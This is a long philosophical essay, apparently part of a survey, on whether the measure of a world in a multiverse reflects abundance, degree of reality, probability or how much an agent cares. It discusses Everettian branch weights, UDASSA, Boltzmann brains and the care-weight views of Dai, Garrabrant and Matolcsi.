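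The case for this view is strongest where measure means abundance. Suppose a rescuer can reach a town of 900 people or a town of 100, but not both. If she picks the smaller town because she likes its architecture, she has made a mistake, at least if she agrees that every life matters equally. If a world of measure 0.9 contains nine times as much experience as one of measure 0.1, ignoring the difference looks like the same mistake. Mallah (2008), in *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation*, identifies measure with the amount of consciousness, and concludes that a world with more of it matters more because the good of the many outweighs the good of the few. This argument depends on the moral premise that equal experiences count equally, which many people already accept.

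### Whether an agent may ignore the real measure

Dai (2001), in the mailing-list exchange *relevance of the real measure*, describes two deterministic universes with measures of 0.9 and 0.1. Their histories are identical until an experiment turns out differently in each. Before the experiment, an agent may bet $10 at even odds on the outcome that occurs in the first universe. Weighted by measure, the bet is worth 0.9 · 10 − 0.1 · 10 = $8. But an agent that cares only about the second universe will refuse it, and Dai sees nothing irrational in that.

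The programmer Hal Finney replied that measure determines how likely an agent is to experience each outcome, so anyone who bets on the low-measure universe will probably experience losing. He compared this agent to someone in a single world who bets on an outcome with a 10 percent chance because he cares only about what happens if it occurs. Dai answered that evolution would eliminate such people from a single world, but that if both universes exist, the agent who bets on the low-measure universe prospers in the universe he cares about, just as the ordinary agent does in hers.

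Finney granted some symmetry here, but he thought measure broke it, since each of us is more likely to encounter the high-measure world. He suggested that one could give two simulated worlds measures of 0.9 and 0.1 by running the first nine times as often. Dai replied that the inhabitants wouldn't notice the extra runs and that it still wasn't obvious why they should care nine times as much about that world. He also denied that an agent's utility should depend only on its own experience. People write wills, for example, although they will never see the effects.

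Finney is right about an agent that cares only about its own future experience and accepts that measure settles how likely each experience is. But he treated that link as part of the theory, and he admitted that explaining it by numbers of copies would require equally arbitrary assumptions. For an impartial agent, the nine runs may matter because they contain nine times as many lives. But someone who thinks an exact repetition adds nothing, like one of the people in Matolcsi's chocolate example, can disagree.

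### Branch weights in quantum mechanics

One candidate for a real measure comes from quantum mechanics. A particle can be in a superposition, a combination of states that a measurement would tell apart. Each state has an amplitude, and under the Born rule the probability of finding the particle in that state is the squared size of its amplitude. On the Everett or "many-worlds" interpretation, all the possible results of a measurement occur. The measuring device, the observer and their surroundings join the superposition, which separates into branches that no longer noticeably affect one another, a process called decoherence. The branches belong to one physical universe, but each serves as a world in an agent's decisions, and its measure is its squared amplitude.

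Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, show a problem with counting branches and treating them all equally, which may seem more natural since every result occurs. In their example, Alice measures a particle with equal amplitudes for "up" and "down". Bob then measures a second particle, but only on the branch where the first was up. Alice hasn't yet looked at any result.

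| Branch after both measurements | Weight | Share by counting |
|---|---|---|
| First up, second up | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| First up, second down | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| First down | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Before Bob's measurement there were two branches, so counting branches gave "first down" a share of one half. His measurement reduced that share to a third, although nothing had happened to Alice, her particle or her detector. The weight of "first down" stayed at one half, because when a branch splits, the weights of the new branches add up to the weight of the original.

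The number of branches isn't well defined. In *Three kinds of branching universe*, an unpublished paper he warns he may no longer endorse, Wallace (2005) explains that a finer description of the same quantum state divides it into more branches, and that there is no finest description. The combined weight of all the branches with a given result is much more stable. Laboratory results also support using the weights, since they follow the Born rule. Sebens and Carroll note that if an Everettian observer had to expect results in proportion to the number of branches, the evidence would already have refuted the interpretation.

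### Deriving the weights from rational choice

This evidence shows which weights an Everettian needs, but not why anyone should base decisions on them. Deutsch (1999), in *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*, argues that a rational agent must act as if the weights were probabilities, and tries to prove this without assuming anything about probability.

In Deutsch's argument, an agent plays a game whose payoff depends on a measurement. Payoffs are in units of utility, and V is the sure payoff the agent would accept in place of the game. Deutsch assumes that adding a constant to every payoff adds the same constant to V. He also assumes that taking the banker's side, where every payoff changes sign, is worth −V.

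Suppose a game worth V pays 10 on "up" and 0 on "down", with equal amplitudes. Subtracting 10 from each payoff gives a game that pays 0 and −10 and is worth V − 10. The banker's side of the original game pays −10 and 0, also with equal amplitudes, and is worth −V. Deutsch treats these two as the same game, so V − 10 = −V and V = 5, as if each result had a probability of 1/2.

Unequal weights reduce to this case. If "up" has weight 2/3 and "down" has weight 1/3, a further measurement can split the "up" branch into two branches of weight 1/3. There are then three branches of equal weight, so for an agent that doesn't care about the extra result, a game that pays x₁ on "up" and x₂ on "down" is worth (2x₁ + x₂)/3.

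The equal case depends on treating two games as the same even though the −10 falls on "down" in one and on "up" in the other. In *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?* (1999), Barnum, Caves and colleagues argue that the derivation contains hidden assumptions about probability. In *Everettian Rationality*, Wallace replies that the flaw they identify doesn't arise on the Everett interpretation.

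An argument in Wallace's unpublished paper depends on every branch being real. If someone erases every trace of which result earned the prize after paying it out, betting on "up" and betting on "down" lead to the same future for the whole universe, with the prize in one branch of weight 1/2 and no prize in another of weight 1/2. An agent that cares only about the prize then has no basis for preferring either bet. Since it doesn't care about the erasure, it should be indifferent between the bets even if nobody erases anything. The argument would fail in a single random world, where only one result occurs and breaks the symmetry.

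In *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, Wallace (2009) formalizes this approach by proving that any agent whose preferences satisfy his axioms ranks bets by their expected utility under the Born weights.

Mallah objects that a physical difference might affect how much a branch counts even if the agent does not care about that difference for its own sake. He mentions a deliberately silly rule by the philosopher David Albert, which multiplies the squared amplitude of a branch by the body mass of the observer in it. The fact that nobody can count branches does not rule this out.

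Wallace replies in his formal proof that every rival rule breaks one of the axioms. Under Albert's rule, for example, an agent's earlier and later selves would disagree about a bet as some of the later selves put on weight, whereas Wallace requires preferences to stay consistent over time. This argument works against anyone who accepts that requirement, but DiGiovanni's updating agent doesn't, because it sees no reason to comply with an earlier self that never bound it. Sebens and Carroll also reject Wallace's version of the requirement, because it treats as irrational some agents they consider rational, such as one whose bets change after someone duplicates him.

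### Deriving the weights from self-location

Sebens and Carroll offer a derivation based on belief. Just after a measurement, before Alice registers the result, each branch contains a copy of her, and all the copies are in the same state of mind. Even if she knows the state of the entire universe, she can wonder which copy she is. Their Epistemic Separability Principle holds that her credence in a detector's result should depend only on the state of herself and that detector.

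Let one screen show "up" or "down" with equal amplitudes, while a second shows a heart on the "up" branch and a diamond on the "down" branch. Compare this with a universe where someone has wired the second screen the other way round, so that the heart goes with "down". Alice and the first screen are in the same state in both universes, so she should give "down" the same credence in each. Alice and the second screen are also in the same state in both, so she should give the heart the same credence in each. Writing P₁ and P₂ for her credences in the two universes,

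P₁(up) = P₁(heart) = P₂(heart) = P₂(down) = P₁(down)

and each result has a credence of 1/2. For unequal weights, extra screens divide the heavier branch into parts equal to the lighter one.

Sebens and Carroll use a stronger form of the principle to also cover cases where several copies live on one branch. Each copy's credence is its branch's weight divided by the sum of the weights for all the copies. Suppose a measurement with equal amplitudes decides how often Sleeping Beauty wakes. If "up" means two wakings on the same branch and "down" means one, all three wakings have a weight of 1/2, so "up" has a credence of 2/3. If a second measurement on the "up" branch instead decides whether she wakes on Monday or on Tuesday, the weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so "up" has a credence of 1/2. Both cases have three possible wakings, but the credence matches a simple count of them only in the first.

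Kent (2014), in *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty*, doubts that there are any suitable probabilities to derive. One difficulty is that Alice may learn the result before she can form a credence about it. According to Sebens and Carroll, decoherence takes less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds in a realistic device, whereas a thought takes tens of milliseconds. They answer that she can work out afterwards what her credence should have been. This is reasonable if there was a correct credence, but Adlam denies that there is one when copies have no way to tell themselves apart. Sebens and Carroll call their principle well motivated but not beyond doubt.

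Alice also needs a reason to bet according to these credences before the branches exist. Suppose she can buy a ticket for $20 that pays $50 if the first particle is "down". Using the weights, her expected gain is ½ · 30 − ½ · 20 = $5, and until they learn the result, all her successors will wish she had bought the ticket. But suppose her successors care about their average wealth. After Bob's measurement, the ticket changes that average by (30 − 20 − 20)/3, a loss of about $3.33. Sebens and Carroll accept that their argument for betting by the weights works only if each successor cares just about her own branch. The philosopher Hilary Greaves treats the weights from the start as measures of how much an agent cares about each branch.

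If a quantum measurement had decided the coin toss in counterfactual mugging, world B would be a real branch with as much weight as A. Someone there would receive $10,000, and an agent in A that cared about this person would have an ordinary reason to pay. But if the coin toss did not split the universe and nothing like B exists anywhere, branch weights give the agent no reason to pay.

### The universal distribution and UDASSA

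A more ambitious proposal gives a measure to experiences in every world a computer could simulate, whatever that world's laws of physics. Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* develops the proposal from ideas of Dai (who has since abandoned it), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and the physicist Max Tegmark. The name combines "universal distribution" with "absolute self-selection assumption".

The universal distribution starts with a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. Toss a fair coin for every bit of its input, and the chance that the tosses spell out a given program of L bits is 2^(−L). The measure of a pattern of information x is the chance that the machine outputs it:

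m(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p))

where the sum runs over all programs p that output x. Short programs contribute the most. UDASSA treats a moment of experience as one of these patterns. The absolute self-selection assumption then tells you to think of your present moment as a random draw from all such moments, with those of higher measure more likely.

Measuring worlds alone would not be enough. Suppose for every n there is a world that takes n bits to describe and contains 2ⁿ inhabited planets. If that world has measure 2^(−n), it adds 2^(−n) · 2ⁿ = 1 to the weighted number of planets. The total over all n is then infinite, so an agent can't compare options by such totals. UDASSA avoids this by also dividing a world's measure among the experiences in it.

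In the *Summary of UDASSA*, Finney strongly suspects that most of the measure of an experience like ours comes from programs with two parts. One part describes a world, and the other is a pointer that locates the experience within it. If the parts are a and b bits long, the program contributes

2^(−(a + b)) = 2^(−a) · 2^(−b)

Shortening the pointer by 10 bits therefore multiplies this contribution by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Two people in the same world can have equally vivid lives but very different measures because one is easier to locate.

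The measure of an experience also depends on how many copies of it a world contains. If a world has 1,024 places and a pointer to each takes 10 bits, an experience that occurs in one place receives 1/1,024 of the world's measure, and one that occurs in four places receives 1/256. But in a world with 4,096 places, each pointer takes 12 bits, so four copies receive only 4/4,096, the same share as the single copy in the smaller world. SIA, by contrast, would favour the world with four copies by four to one. On the measure view, the presumptuous philosopher has no reason to favour a universe just because it is larger in every respect, provided that its description is no longer than the smaller universe's.

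The scheme is consistent with branch weights if a pointer to a branch of weight w is about −log₂ w bits long. A pointer to a branch of weight 1/4 is then two bits long, so the branch receives 2^(−2), or a quarter, of the measure. Unusually regular sequences of results have shorter pointers and so get more measure than under the Born rule, but irregular sequences are so numerous that together they can still have most of the measure.

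### Which machine?

A program's length depends on the universal machine that runs it. If a 20-bit translator lets one machine run another's programs, any pattern has at least 2^(−20) times (about a millionth) as much measure on the first machine as on the second. With translators in both directions, the two measures differ by at most a constant factor, which is the same for every pattern. Over a long series of predictions, accumulating evidence can outweigh a constant factor.

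A single decision has no such protection. Paying in counterfactual mugging is worthwhile only if the measure of B is more than a hundredth of the measure of A. If one machine gives A and B equal measure and another gives A 1,024 times the measure of B, an agent should pay under the first and refuse under the second. For the measure to be a fact about the worlds, one machine would have to be the right one, or some other fact would have to fix the ratio. It is hard to see how anyone could discover such a fact, because someone whose surroundings had a thousandth of the usual measure would see, feel and remember exactly the same things.

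### Boltzmann brains

The universal distribution does better with a problem about counting observers. Suppose the universe ends in an infinitely long heat death, a state in which matter drifts without order. Very rarely, chance fluctuations would assemble a working brain, called a Boltzmann brain, and in infinite time this would happen infinitely often. Boltzmann brains would then infinitely outnumber ordinary people, so simple counting would make it almost certain that you were one.

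Matolcsi argued that UDASSA removes the problem because the pointers to fluctuations are so long. If only about one fluctuation in 2^N matches a given brain of N atoms, locating the matching one by its number takes about N bits. Its measure is then on the order of 2^(−N), negligible for any real brain.

A reader found a much shorter pointer. A program can locate the ordinary person and then search the heat death for the first exact match. This adds only a fixed number of bits, however large the brain. If it adds 20 bits, the Boltzmann copy has about a millionth of the person's measure. Matolcsi accepted the correction but thought most of the solution still held, since a millionth is still small and a Boltzmann brain can do almost nothing to affect its future.

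But the correction makes the choice of machine more important. Another reader noticed that some machines have the search for a match built in and need extra bits to specify the ordinary person. On those machines the Boltzmann copy has the greater measure. More evidence would not reverse the ranking, because the search requires the copy to match whatever the ordinary person has observed.

### Agents who raise their own measure

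Matolcsi's two most troubling cases concern agents who understand UDASSA and act on it. In the first, humanity is one of, say, 2⁶⁰ civilisations, so an ordinary pointer to ours takes about 60 bits. Humanity then builds the largest golden obelisk in the universe, and a program can find us by looking for it. If the new pointer takes 30 bits, the measure of everything that happens around the obelisk increases by a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion.

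A party beside the obelisk would then be worth a billion times as much as the same party without it, so the obelisk would justify almost any amount of resources. But other civilisations have the same incentive, and only one obelisk can be the largest. Unless they agree to stop, they will put their resources into a contest that leaves most of them no easier to find than before.

Someone who believes that measure is real can insist that the winner has done something worthwhile, just as if it had created a billion more happy people. The comparison is weak, because nobody new exists and nobody's life has improved. Matolcsi instead treats the weights as a matter of what he cares about, so he can ignore obelisks.

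In his second case, people design a wonderful world with unlimited time and resources. They write a program for it that includes detailed copies of their own brains. The program might be 10¹⁵ bits long, so this world has almost no measure. Our universe is too limited to run the program, so they print it and paste copies throughout the galaxies. A short program can now simulate our universe, find the most common text in it and run that text. If those instructions take 100 bits beyond the description of our universe, the new world gains at least 2^(−100) of our universe's measure, vastly more than it had before.

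On this view, the designers have made the new world's inhabitants far more real by putting up enough paper, even though nobody has run that world in ours. In 2001, Finney insisted that attaching a larger number to a simulated world can't make it count for more, because the number wouldn't affect the lives inside. Pasting up the text doesn't affect the lives of the new world's inhabitants either. This is a stronger objection than the obelisk objection, because a believer in UDASSA can't attribute it to wasteful competition.

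Schmidhuber's speed prior reduces the measure of slow programs as well as long ones. In effect, it adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so doubling the running time adds one bit. This penalty is small in the obelisk case. Someone who lived six billion years after the Big Bang would have an advantage of about one bit over us, while the obelisk saves 30 bits, enough to offset running the universe a billion times as long. Finding the largest obelisk in all of history might take longer than that, but builders could aim for something a program would find sooner, such as the first obelisk above a certain height. Writing out a world also still works, because its inhabitants' lives can begin almost as soon as a program has found the text.

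The speed prior helps with Boltzmann brains. If a match takes about 2^N times as long to appear as the original brain, the search adds N bits to the penalty, and the measure falls back to around 2^(−N). But the same penalty applies to any world that takes a long time to compute. Dai noted in 2001 that an agent who adopted the speed prior should act as if large-scale quantum computing were impossible.

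## The view that measure is how much an agent cares about each world

If nobody can discover which universal machine is the right one, an agent can treat the weights as part of its own preferences instead of as facts to be discovered. On this reading, the agent cares nine times as much about what happens in a world of measure 0.9 as in a world of measure 0.1, but the first world is no more real, and the agent is no more likely to be in it.

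Dai leans towards this reading because every other one needs a starting measure that seems impossible to justify. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* argues that the prior measure should represent total ignorance, since it comes before any observation, yet any particular measure contains information. For example, someone who inspected a universal distribution could work out which machine it was based on, which the agent had no way to learn before observing anything. Evolution may have built this information into our genes, but Dai thinks we can trust evolution here only if it resembles a long process of updating, and that process would also have needed a starting measure.

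This arbitrariness is a defect if measure stands for belief or degree of reality, because the agent is then making a claim about the world without any basis. But if measure is how much the agent cares about each world, the agent may be entitled to it, as people are entitled to other values they can't justify. Dai concedes that this could add another hard problem to the many that people already have about their values.

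### Why choices cannot separate belief from care

An agent's choices depend on the product of measure and utility, so anyone who watches them can learn the product but not the two factors. Multiply the measure of a world w by a positive number k and divide every utility in that world by k, and for every policy π,

(k · μ(w)) · (U(w, π)/k) = μ(w) · U(w, π)

No policy changes its value, and k can differ from world to world.

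Suppose a village council must decide whether to build a flood wall. The river floods in world F and stays low in world D.

| | Measure of F | Utility in F: wall, no wall | Measure of D | Utility in D: wall, no wall | Value of wall | Value of no wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/4 | 60, 20 | 3/4 | 90, 100 | 82.5 | 80 |
| After the exchange, k = 3 in F | 3/4 | 20, 6⅔ | 3/4 | 90, 100 | 82.5 | 80 |

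The measures in the second row add up to 3/2. Rescaling them to one half each multiplies both values by 2/3, so the wall still has the higher value.

One can therefore describe the same council in at least three ways. It may think a flood has a probability of 1/4 and value the villagers' welfare equally whether or not the flood comes. It may think a flood has a probability of 1/2 and value their welfare a third as much if the flood comes. Or it may think that both worlds are real and care three times as much about D as about the other. In all three cases it builds the wall, and it would accept the same bets and buy the same insurance.

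To tell these descriptions apart, one has to assume that a given outcome is worth the same in every world. The council would give up one unit of utility in D, on the original scale, for anything more than three units in F. If a dry house is worth as much in F as in D, this rate of exchange must come from the measures, which are then 1/4 for F and 3/4 for D. Anyone who infers an agent's probabilities from its bets relies on this assumption. But the council's choices can't confirm it, because they all fit the second description too, in which the same outcome is worth different amounts in different worlds.

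The equivalence also depends on adding up value world by world, as V does. Suppose F and D have equal measure, and a rescuer can save either 40 people in each world, or 100 in one and nobody in the other. Her utility is the square root of the number saved, so each additional life adds less. If only one of the worlds is real, the first option has an expected utility of √40, or about 6.3, and the second has ½ · √100 = 5, so she chooses the first. If both worlds are real, she might instead take the square root of the average number saved across both. The second option then has a utility of √50, or about 7.1, and she chooses it.

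The mathematician Scott Garrabrant, who defends the care reading, expects his own choices to show some difference of this kind. *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (Benya, 2014) is a reply to his view. In the discussion of it, Garrabrant says he might care more about complex worlds than he would if chance had picked a single world to exist. He attributes this to risk aversion.

### Caring about one's future branches

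The philosopher Hilary Greaves arrived at the care reading through quantum mechanics. On the Everett interpretation, a person about to measure a particle will have one successor who sees "up" and another who sees "down". Some defenders of the interpretation, including Simon Saunders and Wallace, held that the person should feel uncertain about which successor she will become, and that probability measures this uncertainty.

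Greaves (2003) rejects this in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*. A person can be uncertain only about a fact she doesn't know. This person knows that each successor will exist and what each will see, and Greaves assumes that there is no further fact about which of them is really her.

Greaves bases her own account on Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is the existence of future people with the right causal and psychological links to oneself. Both successors have these links, so the person has the same kind of reason to care about each of them as anyone has to care about who they will be tomorrow. She still has to decide how much weight each one gets. In Greaves's example, she can sign a form before the measurement. If she signs, her "up" successor will have to eat olives, which she hates, and her "down" successor will get chocolate. If she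 doesn't, neither gets anything. Let chocolate be worth 1, nothing 0 and olives −1, and let "down" have a branch weight of 2/3. Signing is then worth

⅔ · 1 + ⅓ · (−1) = ⅓

so she signs. She does so because she cares more about the successor who gets the chocolate, although she is certain that the other one will exist and eat the olives.

Greaves's account makes one premise of Deutsch and Wallace's argument for the Born weights less obvious. The premise is that a rational agent won't mind how a measuring device works as long as it measures the right quantity. This seems obvious if the agent is uncertain about a single result. But if she cares about all her successors, she might also care how many she has, and one device may produce two branches where another produces many.

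Greaves agrees with Wallace that there is no exact number of branches, so nobody can follow a rule of equal care for each branch. She also finds it very hard to think of any other sensible rule that departs from the Born weights. But she doesn't claim to have proved that a rational agent must use them. She thinks an Everettian can accept that requirement as a basic principle, much as people accept that they should care about their own futures. Someone who doesn't care about his future self is consistent, but few people therefore doubt that such care is rational.

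The comparison is a good defence against the demand for a proof, but only if people already find the principle compelling. Greaves's view also gives the agent less freedom than Dai's reading, because the weights come from physics and a rational agent must care in proportion to them. Across worlds with different laws of physics, there is no squared amplitude to use as a weight, so an agent has to find one elsewhere.

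### What an agent learns from an observation

An agent that treats measure as belief shifts its belief towards the worlds that fit what it observed. If measure is instead how much the agent cares about each world, it has no reason to make this shift, because seeing a blue sky doesn't make people in worlds with a green sky matter less. The agent learns from the observation which worlds it can influence through its next act.

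A reply in the discussion of Matolcsi's essay *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026) illustrates this with dragons. Someone who cares about both worlds with dragons and worlds without them might adopt the policy of getting a sword only after seeing a lot of dragons. If he sees none, he follows the same policy by not getting one.

Suppose he gives dragon worlds 0.9 of his care and dragonless worlds 0.1. A sword costs him 1 in any world and brings a benefit of 4 where there are dragons. In 2 percent of the dragon worlds, by measure, the dragons have stayed hidden, so that he sees none. Getting a sword after seeing no dragons is then worth

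0.9 · 0.02 · (4 − 1) − 0.1 · 1 = −0.046

and he goes without. He still cares nine times as much about dragon worlds, but in most of them he has seen dragons and is following the other branch of his policy. If 0.9 and 0.1 had been his beliefs, he would have updated to a probability of about 15 percent that dragons exist, and again gone without a sword.

In counterfactual mugging, the agent in world A can still influence world B. If it cared equally about the two worlds before, nothing it has learned changes that, so it pays. If it cares more than a hundred times as much about A as about B, it refuses, and on Dai's version of the view it has made no mistake.

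### Equal care for infinitely many worlds

Garrabrant gives each world a care weight that falls with the complexity of its laws. His preferences therefore favor simple worlds, as the universal distribution does for people who treat simplicity as a reason for belief. If every possible experience occurs somewhere, seeing an orderly world is poor evidence that its laws are simple, because people in many complicated worlds see exactly the same order. As Benya explains the position, someone who cares most about the worlds that really are simple should still act as though she lived in one.

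In that discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo doubted that Garrabrant really had such a preference. He thought that before learning of the problem, Garrabrant would have condemned anyone who valued people less because their world had complicated laws. Garrabrant replied that he does value all worlds equally, as far as anyone can when there are infinitely many of them.

His reply makes sense if each world corresponds to an infinite string of bits that a universal machine reads as a program. A larger share of these strings begins with a given short program than with a given long one, because the machine ignores any bits after the program ends. An agent that spreads its care evenly over the strings therefore weights worlds as the universal distribution does, without preferring simplicity for its own sake. But what counts as an even spread depends on the choice of machine. Garrabrant accepts this and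 says that "uniform distribution" has no meaning here until someone chooses a measure.

Infinity creates the same difficulty within a single world. A 2026 paper in the philosophy journal *Noûs* argues that a rational benefactor of infinitely many people must care about some of them more than others. Equal concern is hard to maintain because if every person gets the same positive weight, the weights add up to infinity, and a benefactor who has already helped infinitely many people adds nothing to the total by helping one more. For the weights to add up to one, they must shrink along the list, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do. If the paper is right, anyone with infinitely many people to consider would have to care about them unequally, so unequal care could hardly count against Dai's reading in particular, though who should get more would still be an open question.

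Toby Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) suggests a way to avoid unequal weights. He assigns infinite sums values from the hyperreal numbers, a system in which infinity plus one is larger than infinity, so helping one more person increases the total. The post *PSA* argues that the care reading is unmotivated because probabilities shouldn't depend entirely on preferences. It proposes using Ord's idea to do without a measure of worlds, so that an agent would add up everything it cares about in every possible world.

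As the post acknowledges, such sums seem to depend on the order of the terms. Suppose infinitely many people gain 1 and infinitely many lose 1. If the list alternates between winners and losers, the running total never rises above 1. If it puts two winners before each loser, the total grows without limit, although the list contains the same people. Someone has to choose the order, and using a universal machine to do so may bring back the weighting by simplicity.

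### A weighted set of distributions

Matolcsi agrees with Garrabrant that measure is how much an agent cares about each world, but does not share his attachment to simplicity. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, he says he would find it about as appealing to rank worlds by how dramatic they are and give half his care to the most dramatic, a quarter to the next, and so on. He also thinks it is cheating to settle on simplicity in advance, because simplicity appeals to people who have already seen physics succeed.

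He proposes that an agent hold a whole set of distributions over worlds and moments, each with its own weight. He calls this Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care. If cⱼ is the weight of distribution j, and Vⱼ(π) is the average value that policy π achieves across it, the agent maximises

V(π) = Σⱼ cⱼ · Vⱼ(π)

where every Vⱼ(π) has the same upper limit. A distribution with 2 percent of the weight can therefore never supply more than 2 percent of the total value available. If the agent learns that space contains a hundred times as many stars as it thought, this share stays at 2 percent. Nor can a religion with a weight of one in 20,000 take over the agent's decisions by promising infinite rewards.

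By Matolcsi's rough estimate, only 0.1 percent of his care goes to distributions that favour mathematically simple worlds. They nonetheless determine most of what he does, because his surroundings look simple. He supposes that about a thousandth of his other care might also depend on what he does in a simple-looking world, perhaps because a god who loves drama is watching, and reduces this to a quarter because such stories are strained. That leaves about

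0.999 · 0.001 · ¼ ≈ 0.00025

against the 0.001 he cares about directly, so the other distributions have about 20 percent of the influence on his decisions. He lowers this to 10 percent because he seems unusually well placed to affect worlds that are as they appear, and then to 1 percent because he has little idea how to help the rest. He admits that the numbers are "kind of made up".

Matolcsi's most detailed example is a version of the presumptuous philosopher's problem. Two theories seem equally good, and under both there are a million real worlds, each with a different value of a physical constant from 1 to 1,000,000. Life is possible in all of these worlds under theory A, but in only one, unspecified world under theory B. Scientists measure the constant in our world as 343,551. SIA reduces the probability of B from 50 percent to about one in a million, because A has a million times as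 many inhabited worlds. Matolcsi finds this too severe, and works out his betting odds from six distributions, where p is the weight of the broadest.

| Distribution | Weight | Share that people like us can affect |
|---|---|---|
| All worlds under A or B | p | Half |
| All worlds under A | 0.1p | All |
| All worlds under B | 0.1p | Almost none |
| Worlds with life under A or B | 0.5p | All |
| Worlds with life under A | 0.05p | All |
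| Worlds with life under B | 0.05p | All |

He can affect a total weight of 1.2p. Only the last row gives B a significant part of that weight, so he bets on B as if it had a probability of 0.05/1.2, or about 4.2 percent. But he thinks it quite likely that nobody can affect more than a tiny part of the first three distributions under either theory, because most of space will stay empty. In that case the total is 0.6p, and the betting weight on B is 0.05/0.6, or about 8.3 percent.

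These figures follow from the weight he puts on making life go well on average in worlds where B is true. If he gave no weight to the last two distributions, his figure would return to about one in a million. His only general rule is that two distributions formed by dividing a broader one should together get less weight than the broader one. If the last two rows get equal weights, this rule caps each at just under 0.25p, and the second calculation then gives B nearly 25 percent. The framework is therefore consistent with almost any answer up to that figure.

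Matolcsi's approach gives a sensible result when a prediction succeeds. Suppose B had said in advance that only a world with the constant 343,551 could support life. Under SIA, B would have a probability of only 50 percent even after that value was measured, because each theory has one inhabited world with that value. For Matolcsi, people who measured other values are no longer in the same position as he is, since they saw B fail. He can therefore affect only about a millionth of each of the first five distributions, but all of the last. So he bets on B at odds of more than 20,000 to one.

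Matolcsi also refuses to care more about people for raising their own measure, for example by building the largest obelisk in the universe. He doesn't need a formula that excludes such tricks, because he is only approximating what he would value after long reflection, and he is confident he would not care more about people for this.

But his own distributions reward something similar. Suppose the only living things are 100 beings elsewhere, each suffering at a level of −1. If humanity fills its own part of space with 100 people at a level of 0, the average over living beings rises from −1 to −0.5, although nobody has helped the sufferers. Matolcsi recognises that his view therefore gives someone who cares only about reducing suffering a reason to expand into space, and says this is the conclusion he is least comfortable with. He also worries that he could adjust the weights in any problem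 to get the answer he wanted at the start.

### Wishful thinking

If the weights are up to the agent, it seems free to care only about worlds where everything goes well. A reader of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asked why he shouldn't choose a "wishful thinking" prior if the scientific preference for simple worlds is just one choice among many.

Caring about a world is different from wanting it to be actual. In *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs*, Garrabrant describes a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. He cares nine times as much about the futures where it lands heads, but this means only that he would rather receive a dollar in those futures than in the others. He doesn't want the coin to land heads.

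Care weights also have consequences for action. Suppose a $1 lottery ticket pays $500,000, and the worlds where it wins have a measure of one in a million. Buying it is worth

500,000/1,000,000 − 1 = −$0.50

Someone who cared only about the winning worlds would buy the lottery ticket. Another participant in the discussion of Dai's post asked whether a reader who became convinced that all possible worlds are real would start spending his money on lottery tickets. If he wouldn't, he already cares about the worlds where the ticket loses. By his present weights, switching to caring only about the winning worlds would cost him 50 cents a ticket, so he has no reason to switch.

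This is a good reply to someone who already has care weights and is tempted to change them, but it doesn't help someone who has none and wants to know which to adopt. The reader also said that when he had tried wishful thinking in the past, he experienced failure. On the care reading, he can't conclude from his memories that wishing usually fails across all worlds, because other people in other worlds remember it working. He can conclude only that he is one of the people for whom it failed.

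### Disagreement without error

A related worry is that people with different priors could no longer be wrong. They would simply care about different worlds.

Garrabrant answers by distinguishing beliefs an agent holds as basic from beliefs it derives. In his example, someone who doesn't know that the coin is biased gives heads 50 percent. This person holds a form of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, as basic and derives from it the belief that this coin will behave like other coins. That inference is mistaken by the person's own standards, because it overlooks that Garrabrant chose the coin for a thought experiment. Garrabrant also keeps ordinary probabilities for uncertainty about logic and mathematics. Someone who hasn't calculated the 10,000th digit of π can be wrong about it, whatever worlds she cares about.

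On this view, most everyday mistakes still count as mistakes, but disagreements about basic commitments do not. Garrabrant accepts that someone who cares only about worlds where God exists should act as if God exists, and that this person is not objectively wrong, provided their idea of God is logically consistent.

Kokotajlo objects that one could rescue any theory in this way. Someone might believe that a teapot orbits the Sun between Mars and Jupiter. If the universe is so large that every physically possible thing happens somewhere, she can say she cares most about her copies in solar systems with such a teapot. Kokotajlo also imagines physicists who disagree about what a new collider will show because they favour different measures of simplicity. After the experiment, those who expected the wrong result could say that they must live in a more complicated world than the ones they care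 about most, and that they had made no prediction. Garrabrant concedes there is no objective difference between his position and the teapot believer's. He compares this to morality, where he thinks killing is wrong even though no objective principle makes it so.

Further observations would make the physicists behave more alike. Suppose one cares ten times as much about worlds where theory X is true as about worlds where theory Y is true, and another has the opposite weights. Five experiments then each give a result that is three times as common under X as under Y. If the physicists' acts affect only worlds where people have seen these results, the ratio of their influence over X worlds to their influence over Y worlds rises by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. The first physicist then acts as if the odds were 2,430 to 1 in favour of X, and the second as if they were about 24 to 1.

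Dai argues more generally, in his comments on Benya's post, that a human brain contains a finite amount of information, so nobody can distribute care in a way that differs too much from some universal distribution. The teapot believer can still resist the evidence for a long time if her care is concentrated enough on worlds with a teapot, and no evidence will move her if she gives no weight to worlds without one. Anyone who thinks the believer is mistaken, and not just unusual in what she values, has a strong reason to reject the care reading.

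### Whether care can replace probability

The philosopher Huw Price has questioned whether care can take the place of probability on the Everett interpretation. If only one outcome will be real, an agent can judge a gamble by how good and how likely each outcome is. But on the Everett interpretation every outcome is real, so the distribution of good and bad things among the branches is a fact about the world that the agent may also care about.

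Suppose a person will have two successors with equal branch weights. She can arrange for one to receive 10 units of utility and the other nothing, or for each to receive 4. The formula for V gives these options values of 5 and 4, so the first ranks higher. But a parent with two children might well give each of them 4. Under uncertainty, the clear reason to prefer the first option is that only one person will exist and she has an even chance of getting 10, which does not apply if both successors will exist.

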